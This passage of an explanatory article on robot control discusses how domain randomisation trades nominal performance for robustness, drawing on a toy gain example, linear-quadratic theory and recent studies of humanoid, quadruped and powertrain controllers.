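This gain is lower than the worst-case gain of 2/3. Below 2/3, each cut in the gain reduces the error at $b = 2.5$ five times as much as it increases the error at $b = 0.5$, so the average improves even though the worst case gets worse. Minimising the mean squared error after five steps gives a gain of about 0.64. Longer runs bring it closer to 2/3 because the slowest recoveries come to dominate the average.

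| Gain | Error left at $b = 0.5$ | At $b = 1$ | At $b = 2.5$ | Diverges when $b$ exceeds | With one step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 50% | 0% | 150% | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 (worst case) | 67% | 33% | 67% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.58 (average) | 71% | 42% | 45% | 3.44 | 1.72 |

An adaptive robot doesn't need one gain for the whole range. If nothing disturbs it, it can calculate $b$ from a single step as $b = (x_{t+1} - x_t)/u_t$, and a gain of $1/b$ then removes the remaining error in the next step. Suppose $b$ is 1 and the robot starts 1 unit from the middle with a gain of 2/3, but a bump in the floor pushes it 0.2 units further out during the first step. The formula gives 0.7 instead of 1, so the gain becomes 1.43, and the next step leaves 43% of the error, compared with 33% under the fixed gain. If the robot had started only 0.2 units from the middle, the same bump would have produced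 an estimate of −0.5, and the robot would have steered away from the middle.

Delay narrows the range of floors that any gain can handle. If the robot acts on a position reading that is one step old, the error follows $x_{t+1} = x_t - bk\,x_{t-1}$, which settles only if $bk$ is below 1, compared with 2 without the delay. The worst-case gain then works only for $b$ below 1.5, which no longer covers the range, and with the nominal gain the error doesn't settle even at $b = 1$. The best gain for the whole range is about 0.28, which takes about 25 steps to reduce the error to 1% in the worst case, up from about 11. The robot could allow for the effect of its last command, but predicting that effect requires $b$, which is unknown.

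### Narrow and wide randomisation

For real policies, choosing the width of the randomisation means trading robustness against nominal performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* lists this among its practical tips as the "Robustness-Precision Tradeoff".

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three widths of randomisation for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. In the narrow, reference and wide settings, the masses of its body parts varied by 20%, 40% and 60% either way, and the longest command delay was 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds, respectively. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after narrow randomisation, 0.20 after the reference setting and 0.27 after wide randomisation. These figures appear to come from a simulated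 test with nominal settings and a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second.

The one-gain example predicts the increase from the reference setting to the wide one, but not the narrow result, since a policy trained close to nominal conditions should do best under those conditions. A likely explanation is that the team trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, so even the nominal test contained a reality gap. Some randomisation may therefore improve performance even under supposedly nominal conditions, because a test never matches the training exactly.

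The comparison is limited, though. Sideways speed and turning were about equally accurate at all three widths. In another of the paper's nominal tests, policies trained with the reference randomisation averaged only 0.42 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8. That implies an error of at least 0.38, which is hard to reconcile with 0.20.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, ran a broader comparison on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained policies with PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model), using either no randomisation or one of four increasingly wide ranges. They varied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of body parts. They then tested each policy in 15 environments close to nominal and 15 shifted ones,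 in which masses, for example, were 15% to 30% above or below nominal.

Near nominal conditions, narrow randomisation often did better than none, and widening it further often reduced the benefit. More surprisingly, the two widest settings covered all the shifted environments but didn't consistently beat the two narrower ones there. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, policies trained with narrow randomisation did well in shifted environments that lay entirely outside their training ranges.

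According to the team, wider ranges make the task harder to learn and spread the practice more thinly. Doubling the width of five independent ranges makes the space of possible machines 32 times larger, so the same number of attempts gives each region far less practice. This differs from the one-gain example, where the designer has to compromise even after finding the exact optimum. Hamed and colleagues reported transfer results only for each method's best training run, which may hide some of the harm from wide randomisation if wider ranges make training less reliable.

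### What the worst case costs when there is data

The ranges in these studies were fixed before training. In practice, a team can often measure the machine first, and more measurements reduce the uncertainty. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects the trade-off for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise. The controller is designed to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands.

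In their setting, the team runs $N$ experiments, fits a model and designs a controller in one of three ways. *Certainty equivalence* treats the fitted model as the truth, like choosing $k = 1$. Robust control considers every model in a region that very probably contains the true one. For each model, it compares the controller's cost with the lowest cost possible for that model, and it minimises the largest difference. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the same region. With enough experiments, the excess cost over the best possible controller is at most roughly

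$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H F^{-1})}{N} \;\text{ for certainty equivalence and randomisation,} \qquad \frac{d\,\|H F^{-1}\|}{N} \;\text{ for robust control.}$$

Here $F$ describes how much one experiment reveals about each parameter, $H$ describes how sharply the cost rises when the design uses wrong parameters, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the harm from each kind of error. The bound for robust control treats every kind of error as if it were as harmful as the worst one. Suppose there are ten parameters, and one contributes 1 to the trace while the other nine contribute 0.01 each. The trace bound is then $1.09/N$, and the bound for robust control is $10/N$. These are upper limits on the cost. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control is less efficient, but they have not proved it.

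With few experiments, the advantage can reverse. In the paper's example, an uncontrolled error grows by 5% at each step, and control effort is heavily penalised. If the fitted model puts the growth at 1%, certainty equivalence produces a correction so weak that the true error still grows by 0.8% a step, and the long-run cost is infinite. A controller designed for the highest plausible growth rate is stable, but its cost depends on how wide the plausible range is. Calculations for this example show that designing for 10% growth gives a cost 29% higher than that of the best controller for the true 5%, while designing for 80%, the top of the paper's range, gives a cost about 14 times as high.

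In a numerical test with three state variables and 500 random repetitions, both robust control and domain randomisation stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence and overtook robust control. This supports randomisation as a compromise between the two, although Fujinami and colleagues could prove the low-data advantage only for robust control. They also assumed that the model had the right form, so the result does not cover models that omit an actuator limit, as the catamaran's did.

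Designers can also choose a point between the average and the worst case. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), the same group suggests the *entropic risk*,

$$J_t(K) = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[e^{\,t\,J(K,\Theta)}\right],$$

where $J(K,\Theta)$ is the cost of controller $K$ on a randomly drawn system $\Theta$. A small $t$ gives the ordinary average and a large $t$ approaches the worst case. For two equally likely systems with costs of 1 and 3, the measure is close to 2 when $t$ is tiny, 2.4 when $t$ is 1 and 2.9 when $t$ is 5. The group's experiments with this measure converged, but its proof of convergence covers only the plain average, and only when the sampled systems are very similar to one another.

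### Large models and small computers

A policy that works in more places often needs a larger network, which takes longer to run. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) notes that a bigger network and more training data can in principle make up for the difficulties of wide randomisation. But the resulting policy may be too large for the processors that run control software in cars.

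Their own policy damps vibration in a powertrain, the chain of shafts and gears between a car's motor and its wheels. It acts every 6 milliseconds and has 64 units in each hidden layer. A network with two such layers and ten inputs has about 5,000 parameters and fits in 20 kilobytes. OpenVLA needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and takes more than 50 of the powertrain's control steps to produce an answer. Even with real-time chunking, a robot controlled by such a model reacts late, and as the one-gain example shows, that delay can reduce the range of machines and floors on which the controller is stable. A larger model may therefore lose in robustness some of what it gains in generalisation.

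Diagnosis also gets harder. With the one-gain controller, a technician who knows the robot's position can calculate what the command should have been. An adaptive policy may give two different commands for the same reading because its recent history differs, so the log has to include that history. With a vision-language-action model, the images and the wording of the instruction are also possible causes of a fault. Faults in such a model can also go unnoticed, as when the models in the altered LIBERO scenes ignored their instructions but still completed the familiar tasks.

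On the other hand, generalisation can make operation easier. A company that runs ten warehouses on one general policy has one version to test, monitor and roll back, instead of ten site-specific ones, but one bad update can then stop all ten sites. Evidence on this trade-off is thin, because studies of large models usually measure success and speed rather than the time a technician needs to find a fault.

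### Bent knees and needless stops

Robust behaviour can use more energy and wear out a machine sooner. Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, observed that four-legged robots trained with randomisation carried their bodies lower, which they interpret as a precaution against unexpected disturbances. A lower body bends the knees more sharply, which increases the torque they need. On a leg with two 20 cm segments and the foot directly under the hip, lowering the hip from 30 cm to 25 cm increases knee torque by 18%. Heat in the motor windings grows with the square of the torque, so it rises by about 39%, even when the robot is standing still.

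The catamaran tests showed that a success rate doesn't measure this extra effort, and the drawer-opening test showed that it doesn't measure the strain on a robot's joints either.

Robustness doesn't always increase wear, however. When the position sensor in the one-gain example is noisy, the robot keeps correcting errors that don't exist. At $b = 1$, the variance of its steering commands is a third as high with the more robust worst-case gain of 2/3 as with the nominal gain of 1. The effect of robustness on energy use and wear therefore depends on whether a policy achieves it by stiffening and reacting hard or by making smaller corrections.

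Protective stops involve a similar trade-off. The warehouse robot can normally stop within about 1.2 metres, but a heavy load that halves its deceleration increases the distance to 2.3 metres. If the designers always assume the heavy load, an empty robot also brakes for obstacles it could safely approach more closely. Suppose something comes within 2.3 metres ten times a day, but within 1.2 metres only twice. An empty robot then makes eight needless stops a day and loses 16 minutes of work at two minutes per stop. Weighing each bin would let the robot use the shorter distance when it is safe, which can recover most of that time without removing the protection.

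### An extra module that can be wrong

Adaptation helps a policy generalise, but it gives the robot one more estimate that can be wrong. In the one-gain example, the error in the estimated $b$ is the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the command. If disturbances can reach 0.05 units and the designers want to know $b$ to within 0.25 from a single step, they should update the estimate only after commands of at least 0.2. With a gain of 2/3, the robot gives such commands only when it is at least 0.3 units from the middle. This rule prevents large errors in the estimate, but a robot that stays close to the middle can't detect a change in the floor. Averaging over many steps allows smaller commands to be used, but the robot takes longer to detect a sudden change.

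Xiao and colleagues encountered a related problem in training. Their policy receives advice from a second policy and a predictive model, both trained only in an undisturbed simulator. When they added the suggested action directly to the robot's command, learning was faster at first and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to unreliable advice in situations the advisers had never practised. Their remedy is to give the advice to the policy as an input, which it can learn to ignore, and to shrink the prediction when the model is unsure:

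$$o^{r} = \big(1 - \text{norm}(\sigma)\big)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted next observation and $\text{norm}(\sigma)$ is the model's own uncertainty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When they pushed the robot in a way the model had never encountered, the uncertainty and the true prediction error rose together. The safeguard depends on that link, and a confidently wrong model would still pass on bad advice.

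### Are the trade-offs real?

Some of these losses may come from poor training rather than from a real conflict. In the one-gain example, raising $k$ from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the error at every $b$ in the range, so 0.3 is a worse choice than 0.4. Raising $k$ above 0.4 makes the error at $b = 2.5$ worse, so there the conflict is real. A learned policy may be like the gain of 0.3, in which case better training could improve it under all conditions.

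Xiao and colleagues designed their method to achieve this. While the policy trains with randomisation, advice from the undisturbed simulator gives it an example of a good gait, so it doesn't have to discover one under constant disturbance.

In simulation, this reduced the squared error in linear speed from 0.170 to 0.120 on smooth slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs, compared with ordinary randomised training. Turning got slightly worse on stairs. The method also had lower errors on a real A1 in five scenarios, including an extra 3 kg load and a lawn, averaged over ten trials. One of the largest reported gains, on scattered obstacles, needs checking because both of the method's figures are identical to those for smooth slopes.

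Cha and colleagues instead disturbed the joint torques with the output of a small neural network, which was given random weights at the start of each run. The disturbance varies with the robot's state, so it can imitate effects such as springy joints that the simulator has no setting for. In the nominal test, policies trained this way followed forward, backward and sideways commands more accurately than policies trained with ordinary randomisation, but turning commands slightly less accurately. On a soft gym mat, the real robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every policy trained with the new method. Cha and colleagues conclude that the added robustness did not reduce nominal performance.

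The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because the main alternatives were also trained with disturbances. Testing whether robustness reduces nominal performance requires a controller built only for nominal conditions. Cha and colleagues also left half of their simulated robots undisturbed during training, which alone may have protected nominal performance.

Yonezawa and colleagues did include a nominal specialist. They used a standard formula to design a controller from a simplified model of the powertrain, then trained a policy to add corrections to its commands. During training, they varied six physical parameters, including the width of the gears' backlash, by up to 50%. The table gives the tracking error (lower is better), with the learned results averaged over five training runs.

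| Controller | Nominal model | 100 random powertrains | Spread (standard deviation) | Extreme settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based only | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Randomised policy only | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.09 |

Under nominal conditions, the randomised policy's error was 66% larger than the specialist's, while the combination's was 35% larger. About half of the randomised policy's extra error therefore came from making one network learn the whole task, which the combination avoids. Part of the remaining extra error may also be avoidable, since the team suspects that its randomisation was too wide. On the random powertrains, the specialist had a slightly lower average error than the combination, so the combination's advantage lies in its consistency and its performance in the extreme settings.

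The combination also limits the harm the learned part can do, because the learned corrections can't exceed a fixed size. The team proves that the system's state ends up within a region whose guaranteed size grows in proportion to that limit, so designers can trade the policy's freedom against the guarantee before training. But the proof assumes that the error in the simplified model stays bounded, which is reasonable only while the machine stays within its normal operating region. In the one-gain example, with $k = 1$ and $b = 2.5$, the model error is 1.5 times the distance from the middle. The error therefore grows as the robot drifts, and the robot diverges even though the controller is stable for the nominal model.

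Together, the three studies suggest that ordinary domain randomisation often reduces performance more than necessary. They don't show that a single policy can match a specialist in every condition, and the specialist still performed better under nominal conditions in the one study that tabulated its results.

### The order of work

Much of the performance lost to robustness comes from uncertainty that a team could remove, so it usually makes sense to measure how the machine responds first. If measurements narrow $b$ from 0.5–2.5 to 1.3–1.7, the best worst-case gain is still 2/3, but at most 13% of the error remains after each step, instead of 67%. The team should measure the delay at the same time, because if readings are one step old, the same gain still makes the error diverge for any $b$ above 1.5.

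The next step is to randomise what the measurements left uncertain. In the linear theory, Fujinami and colleagues centre the sampling region on the estimate and shrink it with the square root of the number of experiments, so four times as much data halves the ranges. Results on the Go2 robot are consistent with this, since correcting the simulator reduced jumping errors while wider randomisation increased them. Effects that the simulator can't represent have to be handled separately, for example by adding torque disturbances, as Cha and colleagues did.

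Adaptation can then handle what changes from site to site or during a shift, such as the load or the floor. It comes after randomisation because the robot has to stay in control until it has estimated these conditions. In the one-gain example, a robot that starts with the nominal gain on a floor where $b$ is 2.5 ends its first step further from the middle than it began.

A fallback controller covers conditions outside the training ranges and cases where the adaptation is wrong. A team that adds this controller last can set the switching thresholds from the finished policy's behaviour and avoid some needless stops. But the fallback's speed limits and filters also change how the machine responds, so the team has to add them to the simulator and retrain the policy.

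This order comes from combining separate results, not from a comparison of complete workflows, and some projects have to depart from it. A team without access to the machine cannot do identification, so it must start with wide ranges. If the machine is available but dangerous, the team needs at least a basic emergency stop first, because identification means running the machine before anyone knows how it will respond.
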